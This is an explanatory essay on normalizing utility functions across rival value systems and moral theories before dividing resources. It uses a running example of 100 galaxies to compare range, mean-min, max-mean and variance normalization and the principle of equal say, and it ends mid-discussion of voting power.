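# Normalizing Utilities Across Rival Value Systems Before Dividing Resources

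## Why dividing resources among value systems requires a common scale

In ethics and social choice theory, normalization means rescaling utility functions from different sources so that one can add them up. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is according to one value system, which is a moral theory or set of values that ranks outcomes. Economists were the first to face the problem of finding a common scale, when they tried to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Moral philosophers faced it later, when they asked how someone unsure between several moral theories should act. Much the same problem arises when several value systems have a claim on one stock of resources and someone must decide how much each gets.

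*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a civilization that advanced AI has made enormously rich and that can reach other galaxies. In one of its cases, most people hold common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who think a world is better the more total wellbeing it contains. The majority makes a utopia of the Milky Way, the minority takes all the other galaxies, and both get nearly the best future they could have had. This works because, on the common-sense view, extra galaxies soon add little value. Forethought expects much less from bargaining between views on which every further galaxy is worth as much as the last. Giving a galaxy to one side then usually means a loss for the other, and anyone who wants to divide the galaxies on the merits has to ask on which view each one matters more.

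### What the numbers in a utility function mean

Suppose someone ranks three holiday destinations: Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam third. Any numbers that preserve this order can represent the ranking, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could score 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 2 and 1,000. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam.

To find that out one needs gambles. The method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes and to vary the chance of Cardiff until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Put Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff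 at 1, and Bangkok gets 3/4. (This assumes that the value of a lottery is the average of its prizes, each weighted by its probability.)

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. The new function, u′ = 4u + 1, represents exactly the same preferences. In general, if u represents a value system, so does au + b for any positive number a and any number b. Temperature scales work the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and different-sized degrees, but on both scales the step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C. Every such change of scale preserves ratios of differences, and those ratios are all the information that a utility function of this kind contains. Measurement theorists call this kind of scale an interval scale.

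Some moral outlooks have no measure of how much better one act is than another. Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, mentions the Ten Commandments, which only require some acts and forbid others. The difficulty described next arises even for value systems that do have such a measure.

### Why "it matters more to A than to B" has no meaning yet

Two people may both rank the three cities as above and both be indifferent at a chance of 3/4, even though one loves Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. Their utility functions can still be identical, and the difference would not show even if their preferences matched over every possible lottery. So if one of them is to have Cardiff and the other Bangkok, their utility functions cannot determine who should get which city for the best overall result. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020),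 in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example that nothing in Alice's and Bob's utility functions gives meaning to the claim that the gap between coffee and tea for Alice is twice the gap between beer and vodka for Bob.

The same problem arises between moral theories. Average utilitarianism condemns halving average wellbeing to quadruple the population, while total utilitarianism condemns refusing to do so. For example, if a world of 10 billion people with an average wellbeing of 8 becomes a world of 40 billion with an average of 4, the average falls by 4 and the total rises by 80 billion. The size of these numbers depends on the units, since counting total wellbeing in hundreds of billions turns 80 billion into 0.8, so they don't show that the total view has 20 billion times as much at stake. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim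 that a difference in value on one system is larger than, smaller than or equal to a difference on another. Some philosophers hold that no such comparison is ever true.

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individual rankings into one collective ranking, has a precise definition of the missing comparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that if welfare is measurable but not comparable between people, replacing each person's welfare function W with aW + b preserves all the information, even if a and b differ from person to person. If units of welfare are comparable, a must be the same for everyone, though b may still vary. The claim "her gain is three times his" then stays true under every permitted change of numbers, whereas if a can differ between people, such a change can make it false.

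Kenneth Arrow, who thought comparisons of utility between people were meaningless, looked for a method that turns every possible set of individual preferences into a complete and consistent ranking. The method had to respect unanimous preferences, rank any two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two, and let no single person dictate the ranking. Arrow proved that no method based on rankings meets all these conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Amartya Sen later showed that replacing the rankings with interval-scale utilities does not help if the utilities remain incomparable. With a common unit, the sum of utilities meets every condition. Common levels or a common zero point would also avoid the impossibility, but would permit different rules. Some rules for dividing resources do not need a common unit.

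R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa remarked in 1957 that two people seeking a common unit of utility seem to have no "outside thing" that both can measure, as two carpenters can both measure the same plank. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out that adding t units of such a thing must raise every party's utility by t, whatever the starting point. Money meets this condition if each person's utility is the amount of money held plus some function of everything else. Galaxies, the apparent natural candidate here, fail it as soon as one value system has enough of them that one more adds nothing to its utility.

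Even when two systems each value every galaxy equally, the condition allows more than one common unit. The unit could be a parcel containing one galaxy for each system. It could also be a parcel containing one galaxy for the first system and two for the second, in which case a galaxy given to the first counts twice as much as one given to the second. Caradonna and Raines note that different common units generally lead to different rankings of the options when utilities are added up, and that choosing a unit requires further economic or normative grounds.

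### The weighted sum

The rule that needs the scale is short. For each option, multiply every system's utility by that system's weight, add the products, and choose the option with the largest total:

V(option) = w₁u₁(option) + w₂u₂(option) + … + wₙuₙ(option)

A value system's weight is how much it counts before considering how much is at stake. When people with different values share resources, the weight might be the fraction of people who hold the system. When one person is unsure which moral theory is true, the weight is that person's credence in the theory. Writers on the second case call utility "choice-worthiness", so the rule becomes "maximize expected choice-worthiness". In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this rule for theories with interval scales and comparable units, arguing that one should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts.

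The rule is appealing largely because it is sensitive to stakes. Makins describes someone who thinks that eating meat is probably fine but sees a small chance that it is gravely wrong. Giving up a slightly tastier meal seems sensible, but simply following the most likely theory could not justify it. The best reason for adopting the rule therefore assumes that someone has already put the theories on a common scale. Without one, we can't say that a grave wrong on one theory outweighs a slight benefit on another.

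Suppose we replace each uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ. The constants bᵢ add the same amount to every option's total, so they don't change the order of the options. This is why, as Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out, the rule requires comparable differences in value but not comparable levels. The multipliers aᵢ can change which option wins unless they are all equal.

In a case from Makins, a lottery winner wants to give the money away and has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that puts family first. The impartial theory assigns a value of 1,000 to donating to the charity Malaria Consortium and 10 to helping relatives. The family theory assigns them 40 and 60, respectively.

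- Charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424
- Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

Dividing the impartial theory's numbers by 100 gives 10 and 0.1. These still represent the same theory, because its ranking and ratios of differences are unchanged. But the totals become 28 for the charity and 36.04 for the family, which reverses the recommendation. Any divisor above 33 would reverse it. Makins calls this the Scale Problem and remarks that advice which depends on an arbitrary choice of scale is no advice. The problem can arise even without a deep disagreement about the nature of value. For example, it affects someone who is certain that health care should favour the worse off and unsure only how much extra weight they deserve.

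In the sum, multiplying a system's utilities by a number has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that number. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses this fact to drop the weights from a family of fairness measures by building them into the utilities. A system with a weight of 0.1 and utilities multiplied by 9 has the same influence as a system with a weight of 0.9 and unchanged utilities. Counting heads or credences, however carefully, therefore doesn't determine how much influence each system has until the scale is set. A system's scaled weight, a, is its weight times its scale factor.

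### How a scale factor becomes a share

How many galaxies a given a is worth depends on how quickly additional galaxies lose value. Engineers who divide bandwidth in communication networks have a formula that covers the main cases. In *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem*, Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2018) maximize a weighted sum of utilities, where a party with amount x has utility x^(1−α)/(1−α), or ln x when α = 1. The number α measures how fast returns diminish. At α = 0 they do not diminish, and utility is x. At α = 1/2 utility is 2√x, where the factor of 2 makes no difference.

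For a single stock and any α above 0, the best division is the one where a small extra amount would add equally to the total whichever party received it. Otherwise, moving a small amount from one party to another would raise the total. So a/x^α is the same for every party, and each party's share x is proportional to a^(1/α).

For example, two value systems might divide 100 galaxies. Both have the same kind of utility function, with scaled weights of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, and the first receives x galaxies.

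If utilities are linear and the first system receives x of the 100 galaxies, the total utility is 2x + (100 − x) = 100 + x. Each galaxy moved to the first system raises the total, so that system receives all 100. Scaled weights of 1.01 and 1 would give the same result, while exactly equal weights would make every division tie.

Suppose two value systems divide 100 units of resources, and their utilities are 2 log x and log(100 − x). The marginal utility of resources is then 2/x for the first system and 1/(100 − x) for the second. These are equal when x is about 66.7, so the shares that maximize total utility are proportional to the coefficients on the logarithms, 2 and 1.

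Square-root utilities give an intermediate split. Marginal utilities are equal when 2/√x = 1/√(100 − x). Squaring both sides gives x = 4(100 − x), so the first system receives 80 galaxies and the second receives 20. Each system's share is proportional to a².

The table also includes −1/x (α = 2), a function whose returns diminish even faster. The second column shows how many guaranteed galaxies would be as good as an even chance of 10 or 40. The remaining columns show how many of the 100 galaxies go to the system with the larger scaled weight.

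| Utility | Certain equivalent of 10 or 40 | Scaled weights 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 25 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| √x | 22.5 | 54.8 | 80 | 99.0 |
| ln x | 20 | 52.4 | 66.7 | 90.9 |
| −1/x | 16 | 51.2 | 58.6 | 76.0 |

A value system's ranking of gambles determines the second column, and therefore which row the system belongs in, but no ranking of gambles determines the ratio at the top of the other columns. A mistake about that ratio can misallocate a few galaxies when returns diminish quickly, and even the smallest mistake can misallocate all of them when returns don't diminish. This is a particular problem for dividing the resources of the cosmos, because Forethought argues that if people deliberately decide how to use them, most will go to the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly.

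### The running example: one hundred galaxies

Real value systems may have utility functions with different shapes, and the methods of normalization differ most when they do. To compare the methods, suppose we divide 100 galaxies between the linear view and one rival at a time. Each option gives x galaxies to the linear view and y = 100 − x to the rival. The two views have equal weights unless stated otherwise.

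- The linear view has utility x. Every galaxy it receives adds the same value. A total utilitarian who can fill any galaxy with equally good lives holds a view of this kind.
- The satiable view has utility min(y, 10), which means y up to 10 galaxies and 10 from there on. The common-sense view in Forethought's case, content with its own corner of the universe, comes close.
- The all-or-nothing view has utility 1 if y is at least 60, and 0 otherwise. One might think of a project with a minimum size, such that 59 galaxies are as useless as none.

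Let k be the rival's scale factor, with the linear view's set at 1. If the rival is the satiable view and it receives y of the 100 galaxies, the total is (100 − y) + k × min(y, 10). Each of the first ten galaxies given to the satiable view changes the total by k − 1, and each further galaxy lowers it by 1. If k is above 1, however large, the total is highest when the satiable view receives 10 galaxies and the linear view 90. If k is below 1, it is highest when the linear view receives all 100. If k is exactly 1, every division that gives the satiable view between 0 and 10 galaxies ties.

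When the rival view is all-or-nothing, only two divisions can give the highest total. Giving the rival nothing yields 100, and giving it 60 galaxies yields 40 + k. As k rises past 60, the best division jumps from giving the rival nothing to giving it 60 galaxies.

The three functions as written correspond to k = 1, but that choice of scale is arbitrary. The same all-or-nothing view could be written as "100 if y is at least 60, and 0 otherwise", and adding the numbers as they stand would then give it 60 galaxies instead of none. A method of normalization therefore has to supply a value of k and justify it.

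## Range normalization gives every value system the same distance from worst to best

The best-known way of choosing k looks only at the two ends of each value system's ranking. Range normalization treats the distance from the worst option to the best as equal for every system. It replaces each utility function u with

û(option) = [u(option) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)]

The worst option then has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. If a system rates all the options equally, the formula would divide by zero, so every option gets the same number instead, and the system has no effect on the result. Multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change û.

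Economists call this the zero-one rule, and ranking options by the sum of such utilities is called relative utilitarianism. The rule goes back at least to Isbell in 1959. Ted Lockhart introduced it to the debate on moral uncertainty in 2000 as the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote in full. Under this principle, one should treat the different theories' best possible actions in a situation as equally right, and their worst as equally wrong. If a theory rates all the actions equally, they all count as maximally right on that theory. Lockhart set the scale by the actions possible in a single situation, while other writers use a much wider option set. Here, the option set contains every division of the 100 galaxies.

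### The running example on this scale

The linear view scores 0 when it gets nothing and 1 when it gets all 100 galaxies, so each galaxy is worth 1/100. The satiable view reaches 1 with ten galaxies, so each of those ten is worth 1/10, and k is 10. The all-or-nothing view jumps from 0 to 1 at 60 galaxies. That jump is worth 100 times as much as one galaxy is to the linear view, so k is 100.

Let w be the rival's weight and 1 − w the linear view's. Each of the first ten galaxies given to the satiable view adds w/10 to the weighted sum and subtracts (1 − w)/100, so this view receives its ten galaxies if w is above 1/11, or about 9.1%, and nothing if w is below that. Giving 60 galaxies to the all-or-nothing view adds w and subtracts 0.6(1 − w), so this view receives them if w is above 37.5%. At equal weights, either rival gets all the galaxies it can use.

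If the rival is a second linear view, both have the same range and k is 1, so whichever view has the larger weight still gets all 100 galaxies.

### Hausman's argument from preference satisfaction

Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues that the zero-one rule follows from the theory that people are well off to the extent that the world is as they prefer it to be. His argument uses no premise about fairness, whereas most defenders of the rule have presented it as a fair way to treat people. On this theory, a utility number only marks how high an outcome stands in someone's ranking. Suppose Ira and Jill are each at the bottom of their own rankings. Neither has any preference satisfaction, so someone who insists that Jill is still worse off must be thinking of something else, such as how much she suffers. By the same reasoning, two people at the top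 of their rankings are equally well off. If everyone is equally well off at the top and equally well off at the bottom, the zero-one rule follows for everyone in between.

Range normalization only works if the scale has a top and a bottom. On a scale without limits, every outcome is infinitely far from both ends. Hausman meant the rule to apply to a person's ranking of everything he or she has ever conceived of, so people who are good at imagining bliss come out worse off than others in similar circumstances. Hausman accepted that the rule conflicts with our ordinary judgements about who is better off, and took this as a reason to give up the preference theory of welfare.

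In *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons: A Critical Note*, Weintraub replied that Hausman's arguments fail to show that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also reject the claim, since one can equate other statistics of a utility function, such as its variance. But pointing to other formulas doesn't quite answer Hausman, who would ask how someone whose preferences are completely satisfied could be less satisfied than someone else. A better reply, when the parties are value systems, is that Hausman's argument applies only if their rankings are all we have to go on. When a total utilitarian calls an outcome terrible, for example, they mean that it contains a great deal of suffering, and only incidentally that it ranks low.

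### What the axioms require

Economists have also tried to derive the rule from conditions on the final ranking of options. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) show that scaling each utility function from 0 to 1 and adding the results is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. The main condition they weaken requires the ranking of two options to depend only on preferences between those two. They argue that we can't tell how strongly someone prefers one option to another without comparing both with other options.

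*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example from Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer option x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness and will recover under y but die under x. Arrow's condition lets us use only the children's preferences between x and y, and on those x wins by four to one. But suppose we also consider how each of the four would rank an outcome in which he or she is the one to die. On a scale from that outcome to the best one, an extra toy is worth almost nothing, while the fifth child's life is worth nearly the whole scale.

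The proofs build on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that every party's ranking and the final ranking order lotteries by expected utility. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if every party ranks one lottery at least as high as another, so does the final ranking, and if at least one of them also ranks it strictly higher, so does the final ranking. Under these assumptions, the final ranking orders lotteries by a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. The theorem does not determine the multipliers in this sum, so k could still be any positive number.

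Dhillon and Mertens's proof is intricate. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler one that determines the multipliers in three steps. They write all the utility functions on the 0-to-1 scale and ask what a system's multiplier can depend on.

Under the first axiom, Separability, the rate at which the final ranking trades one party's prospects against another's depends only on those two parties' preferences. This rules out giving a party extra influence because its preferences are unusual. Each party's multiplier can then depend only on its own utility function.

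The second, Invariance, concerns redundant options. An option is redundant if some lottery over the other options is exactly as good for every party. If we change one party's utility for such an option and the option stays redundant, the rates of exchange must stay the same. By making many small changes of this kind, we can turn any utility function that runs from 0 to 1 into any other. The multiplier therefore can't depend on the content of the utility function, so no party can lose influence for having bad preferences.

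Finally, Anonymity requires that the ranking not depend on which party has which preferences. So all the multipliers are equal, and the final ranking is by the unweighted sum of the 0-to-1 utilities.

The invariance axiom ties the scale to the best and worst utilities. Moving an option in the middle of a ranking changes the average and spread of the utilities but leaves the best and worst where they were, so a scale based on the average or spread would violate the axiom.

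In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) need only one axiom beyond Harsanyi's, along with a particular measure of preference strength. Suppose someone finds one lottery as good as a 70% chance of their best option and a 30% chance of their worst, and another as good as a 40% chance of the best and a 60% chance of the worst. The strength of their preference between the two lotteries is 0.3. The added axiom, Impartiality, says that if two parties have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the final ranking must rank the two lotteries equally.

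In the running example, switching from giving all 100 galaxies to the linear view to giving all 100 to the satiable view moves the linear view from its best option to its worst and the satiable view from its worst to its best. The strengths are both 1, so the two divisions must be equally good. On the original scales, that means 100 = k × 10, so k is 10. If the rival is the all-or-nothing view, 100 = k × 1, so k is 100.

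Karni and Weymark acknowledge that this measure of strength does not follow from the preferences themselves. They adopt it as a normative judgement, citing the economist Lionel Robbins, who held that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Their argument is therefore less independent than it looks, because anyone who accepts the measure has already accepted most of the conclusion.

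Peitler and Schlag reach the same result without a measure of strength. Suppose the only two options are to give everything to the linear view or everything to the satiable view. They call such options polar, because each is the best for one party and the worst for everyone else. Swapping the names of the parties and the names of the options leaves the problem unchanged, so a rule that ignores names must rank the two options equally. Every other division of the resources is, for each party, exactly as good as some lottery over the two polar options. Under one of their axioms, adding such divisions must not change how the original options compare. Giving everything to one view is therefore still as good as giving everything to the other, and k is again 10. Unlike Dhillon and Mertens's theorem, theirs also covers parties with identical preferences. If 30 of 100 people hold a value system, its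 utility enters the sum 30 times, which gives it a weight of 30%.

The axioms begin with no comparisons between parties and end with a complete scale, which may seem odd. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, noticed this in an earlier derivation and thought that if any one axiom was responsible, it must be Anonymity, which forbids different scales for different individuals. Someone who believes that one value system has more at stake than its rivals will reject this axiom, because swapping the parties' names is harmless only if the names carry no information about stakes. Without such information, Anonymity is hard to reject, and the remaining question is whether options between the best and the worst should affect the scale.

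The rule can also reverse a comparison made in dollars. In an example from Peitler and Schlag, a monopolist either charges students $20 and adults $35 or charges everyone $30. The single price lowers the students' consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, from $10,000 to $2,500 and raises the adults' from $61,250 to $80,000. In total dollars, the single price is better. But if we scale each group's surplus so that 1 is the most it could get, the students fall from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults rise only from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, the separate prices are then better. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the adults' larger surplus reflects greater benefits or just more money, which the rule doesn't take into account.

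These results assume a fixed set of options. As *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes, Arrow observed in 1951 that adding or deleting options that are worse for everyone can change how the rest are ranked.

### Sen's and Sepielli's alternatives

Amartya Sen objected in 1970 that other rules are just as symmetric as range normalization. One such rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes the utilities of all their options add up to 1. If everyone faces the same number of options, this gives everyone the same distance from the worst option to the average one. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this mean-min normalization. Andrew Sepielli asked in 2013 why Lockhart hadn't instead made the distance from the average to the best the same for everyone, which is max-mean normalization.

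To apply these rules to the galaxies, we need each view's average utility. If we count every division equally, the average is 50 for the linear view, 9.5 for the satiable view and 0.4 for the all-or-nothing view. The table shows how much weight a rival needs against the linear view.

| Rule | Distance treated as equal | Satiable view gets 10 galaxies if its weight is above | All-or-nothing view gets 60 if its weight is above |
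|---|---|---|---|
| Range | worst to best | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| Mean-min | worst to average | 16.0% | 32.4% |
| Max-mean | average to best | 1.0% | 41.9% |

When the views have equal weights, all three rules divide resources the same way, but a satiable view with a weight of 5% gets everything it can use under max-mean and nothing under the other two rules.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have a test for such rules. They call a theory Top-Heavy if most options are close to the best and a few are far worse, and Bottom-Heavy if most are close to the worst and a few are far better. Turning a Top-Heavy theory upside down makes it Bottom-Heavy. Since the two differ in no other way, an even-handed rule should give them the same scale factor. The satiable view is Top-Heavy, because nine tenths of the divisions are perfect for it. Its mirror image assigns no value to the first 90 galaxies and one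 unit to each of the last ten. Max-mean gives the satiable view a scale factor 19 times as large as its mirror image's, and mean-min does the opposite. Range normalization gives both the same factor. So Sen and Sepielli are right that a symmetrical definition isn't enough to recommend a rule, but their own examples fail a fairly modest test that range normalization passes.

Sen's rule has had more success outside philosophy. Computational social choice studies collective decisions with the tools of computer science, and *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) reports that the standard assumption in its work on allocating items is that each agent's utilities for all the items add up to one. Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, proposes a similar rule for moral uncertainty. Each theory gets the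 same number of points, which are spread over the options in proportion to their value, much as voters in some elections can spread several votes over the candidates. Leicht doubts that the Top-Heavy test shows anything unfair. A Bottom-Heavy theory favours one option, while a Top-Heavy theory rates many as fairly good, so if we have to pick a single option, it seems reasonable to give the Bottom-Heavy theory more influence. This argument has some force for choices between a few distinct acts, but it is less convincing for the galaxies, where the satiable view would lose influence merely for being easy to satisfy.

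Unlike Sen, Leicht doesn't always set the worst option at 0, so the rule can reflect differences in stakes. For example, the choice might be between a world of a trillion people with a wellbeing of 100 each and a world of a hundred people with a wellbeing of 101 each. With 100 points to distribute, total utilitarianism gives nearly all of them to the larger world, while average utilitarianism gives 49.75 to the larger world and 50.25 to the smaller. The larger world then wins unless credence in average utilitarianism is above 99.5%. Under range normalization, the theory with the higher credence would win.

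However, the fixed-sum rule's result depends on where zero lies, which doesn't matter under range normalization. Subtracting 100 from both of average utilitarianism's numbers, which an interval scale permits, turns them into 0 and 1, and all its points then go to the smaller world. Leicht replies that most theories with a measure of value have a natural zero or meaningful ratios, and leaves the choice open for those that don't.

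### The case of Sophie

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord nevertheless reject range normalization as well, because it ignores too much in the following case. Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing is better than ten billion happy lives and nothing is worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying.

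On the absolutist theory, a lie takes Sophie from the top of the scale to the bottom, while on the utilitarian theory, saving a few people moves her up only a tiny fraction of the scale. Suppose that a happy life and a life of agony count as equal and opposite, so that the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long. To outweigh a 1% credence in absolutism, a lie would have to save about 200 million people. Even if that credence were only 0.000001%, the lie would have to save about 200 people. So Sophie must tell the truth to the murderer and side with absolutism in almost every other decision, although she is nearly certain it is false.

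The verdict depends on the scale covering all the decisions Sophie might face. If we apply Lockhart's principle only to the two options at the door, lying is best on one theory and worst on the other, so the theory with 99% credence determines the choice. But the problem returns whenever the option set includes rare extremes. The absolutist theory puts nearly every option at one of two levels, which Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call Bipolar. The utilitarian theory is an Outlier theory: most options lie close together in the middle, and a few lie far out in both directions. Giving both theories equal ranges therefore leaves the utilitarian theory with almost no influence on ordinary choices.

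A defender of the range rule could say that this reflects what absolutism claims, since on that theory nothing is worse than a lie. Yet absolutism would have far less influence if the utilitarian theory's best and worst outcomes were closer together, even if no one ever came near either of them. It is hard to see why such remote outcomes should decide what Sophie says to a murderer. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to give up Invariance, the axiom that stopped the options in the middle from affecting the scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord do so by equalizing the variance of the utilities instead of their range.

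## Variance normalization and the principle of equal say

The variance of a utility function is the average squared distance of the options' utilities from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Variance normalization gives every value system the same standard deviation by replacing each utility function u with

z(option) = [u(option) − mean of u] / (standard deviation of u)

Statisticians call these numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit, such as a child's height and reading score. A z-score of 2 means an option is two standard deviations better than the system's average option. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect which option wins, so only the division can change the result.

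Suppose one value system rates four options 0, 0, 10 and 10, while another rates them 0, 5, 5 and 10. Range normalization scales both equally because both run from 0 to 10. But their standard deviations are 5 and about 3.5, so after variance normalization the best and worst options are 2 units apart for the first system and about 2.8 for the second. Switching from range to variance normalization therefore shifts influence from a system that sorts everything into good and bad to one that puts most options in the middle.

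Sophie's case seemed to call for such a change. Suppose half of her options involve a lie, and the standard deviation of the utilitarian theory is a thousand happy lives. Lying is then two standard deviations worse than not lying on the absolutist theory, which counts as much as two thousand lives on the utilitarian theory. With 1% credence in absolutism, Sophie may lie if it saves more than about 20 people, whereas range normalization required about 200 million. The answer still depends on how common lies are among the options. If only 1% of them involve a lie, lying is about ten standard deviations worse and has to save about 100 people.

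### What the rivals of the linear view receive

If we count every division of the 100 galaxies equally, the standard deviation is 28.87 for the linear view, 1.76 for the satiable view and 0.49 for the all-or-nothing view. Dividing 28.87 by each of the other two gives a k of about 16.4 for the satiable view and 58.9 for the all-or-nothing view.

The satiable view now receives its ten galaxies if its weight is above about 5.7%, compared with 9.1% under range normalization. Its utility is the same for most divisions, so its standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies the differences that remain. The all-or-nothing view needs a weight of about 50.5% to get its 60 galaxies, up from 37.5%. At equal weights, 60 galaxies are worth 2.04 standard deviations to it and 2.08 to the linear view, so it gets nothing, whereas range normalization gave it all 60.

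Whether an all-or-nothing project gets its galaxies depends oddly on how many it needs. At equal weights, a project that needs 58 or fewer gets them, one that needs between 59 and 87 gets none, and one that needs between 88 and 99 gets them all. Very few divisions satisfy a view with so high a requirement, so its utilities vary little and normalization multiplies them by a larger factor. It is hard to see why needing 90 galaxies should give a view a better claim than needing 70.

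### Equal say and its motive

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend variance normalization by appealing to a principle of equal say, which requires value systems of equal weight to have equal influence on the decision. They want a method that stays neutral about which moral theory is correct. If someone is very confident in a theory, the method shouldn't generally recommend acts that are very bad according to that theory, whatever that theory is.

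A careless choice of scale can violate the principle of equal say. Suppose someone has much more credence in average than in total utilitarianism and assumes that the two agree about how much is at stake in worlds with only one person. Since the real world contains billions of people, total utilitarianism then determines the answer to almost every question on which the theories disagree, despite its low credence. If we instead assume that they agree about the stakes in worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines almost everything.

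In another of their cases, someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and has 0.0001% credence in a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10^100 lives. If, as seems natural, both views value a life equally and the second adds a very strong reason not to lie, then this person must not lie even to save billions of people.

Giving theories equal say requires a way to measure their influence, and Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord offer two. One could still object to equal say itself, on the grounds that some theories have more at stake and that we owe fairness to people rather than to theories.

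### Influence as distance from indifference

A theory that rates all options equally has no influence, so we might measure a theory's influence by how far its utility function is from indifference. On this account, each theory starts out rating all options equally, and we raise or lower its ratings until every theory is the same distance from indifference.

With only two options, A and B, we can draw this on a graph. Each utility function is a point, with the utility of A as its horizontal coordinate and the utility of B as its vertical one. The indifferent functions lie on the diagonal, where the two coordinates are equal. The table lists the three theories from the paper's example and adds their standard deviations and distances from the diagonal.

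| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of A | −4 | 3 | 4 |
| Utility of B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the diagonal | 3.54 | 0.71 | 2.12 |

The nearest point on the diagonal is the one where both coordinates equal the theory's mean. For Theory 1, that point is (−1.5, −1.5), and the Euclidean (straight-line) distance to it is √(2.5² + 2.5²) = 3.54. With n options, the distance is √n times the standard deviation. Since √n is the same for every theory, theories at equal distances from the diagonal have equal standard deviations.

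To normalize the theories, we move each point straight towards the diagonal or away from it until its standard deviation is 1. Theory 1 becomes (−2.5, −0.5), Theory 2 becomes (2.5, 4.5) and Theory 3 becomes (3.5, 1.5). The gap between A and B is now 2 for all three, so B wins if Theories 1 and 2 together have more weight than Theory 3. Any method that equalizes a statistic of this kind gives the same result when there are only two options.

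With more options, the choice of distance metric matters. Suppose there are a great many options, and one theory rates a single option 1 higher than the rest, which it rates equally. Another theory rates two options 1 higher than the rest. By Euclidean distance, the second theory has about 1.41 times as much influence as the first. The l1 metric adds up the differences and gives the second theory twice as much influence. The maximum metric uses only the largest difference and gives both theories the same influence.

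Each metric leads to its own normalization. Under the l1 metric, theories have equal say when the average distance between an option's utility and the median utility is the same for each theory. Under the maximum metric, the distance to the nearest indifferent function is half the range, so equal say requires range normalization. Someone who prefers the maximum metric can therefore use the equal-say argument to defend the rule that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord want to replace.

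They acknowledge that Euclidean distance isn't obviously the right choice. Its special feature is that it treats all directions in the space alike, so rotating the axes leaves every distance unchanged. This simplifies the geometry, but each axis here stands for an option, and a rotated axis doesn't stand for anything one could choose. The argument still counts against max-mean and mean-min normalization, which don't correspond to any natural notion of distance.

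### Influence as voting power

The other argument better explains why differences should be squared, and MacAskill and colleagues find it more compelling. In voting theory, a person's voting power is the probability that their vote decides the election, if every way the others might vote is equally likely. Theories have credences instead of votes, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens when a theory receives a tiny amount of extra credence and we know nothing about how the rest is divided.

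Let S be the weighted sum of the normalized utilities before the change, and T the normalized utility function of the theory that gains credence. If the extra credence is p, the new sum is (1 − p)S + pT. Suppose T favours option A, while S puts option B ahead. The extra credence reverses their order if B's lead is smaller than

[p / (1 − p)] × [T(A) − T(B)]

If p is 1% and T rates A 10 units above B, the change overturns any lead B has of less than about 0.10. If T rates A 20 units above B, it overturns any lead of less than about 0.20. For a very small p, the chance that B's lead is small enough to overturn is proportional to the gap T(A) − T(B). The chance of affecting three or more options at once is so much smaller that the proof can ignore it.

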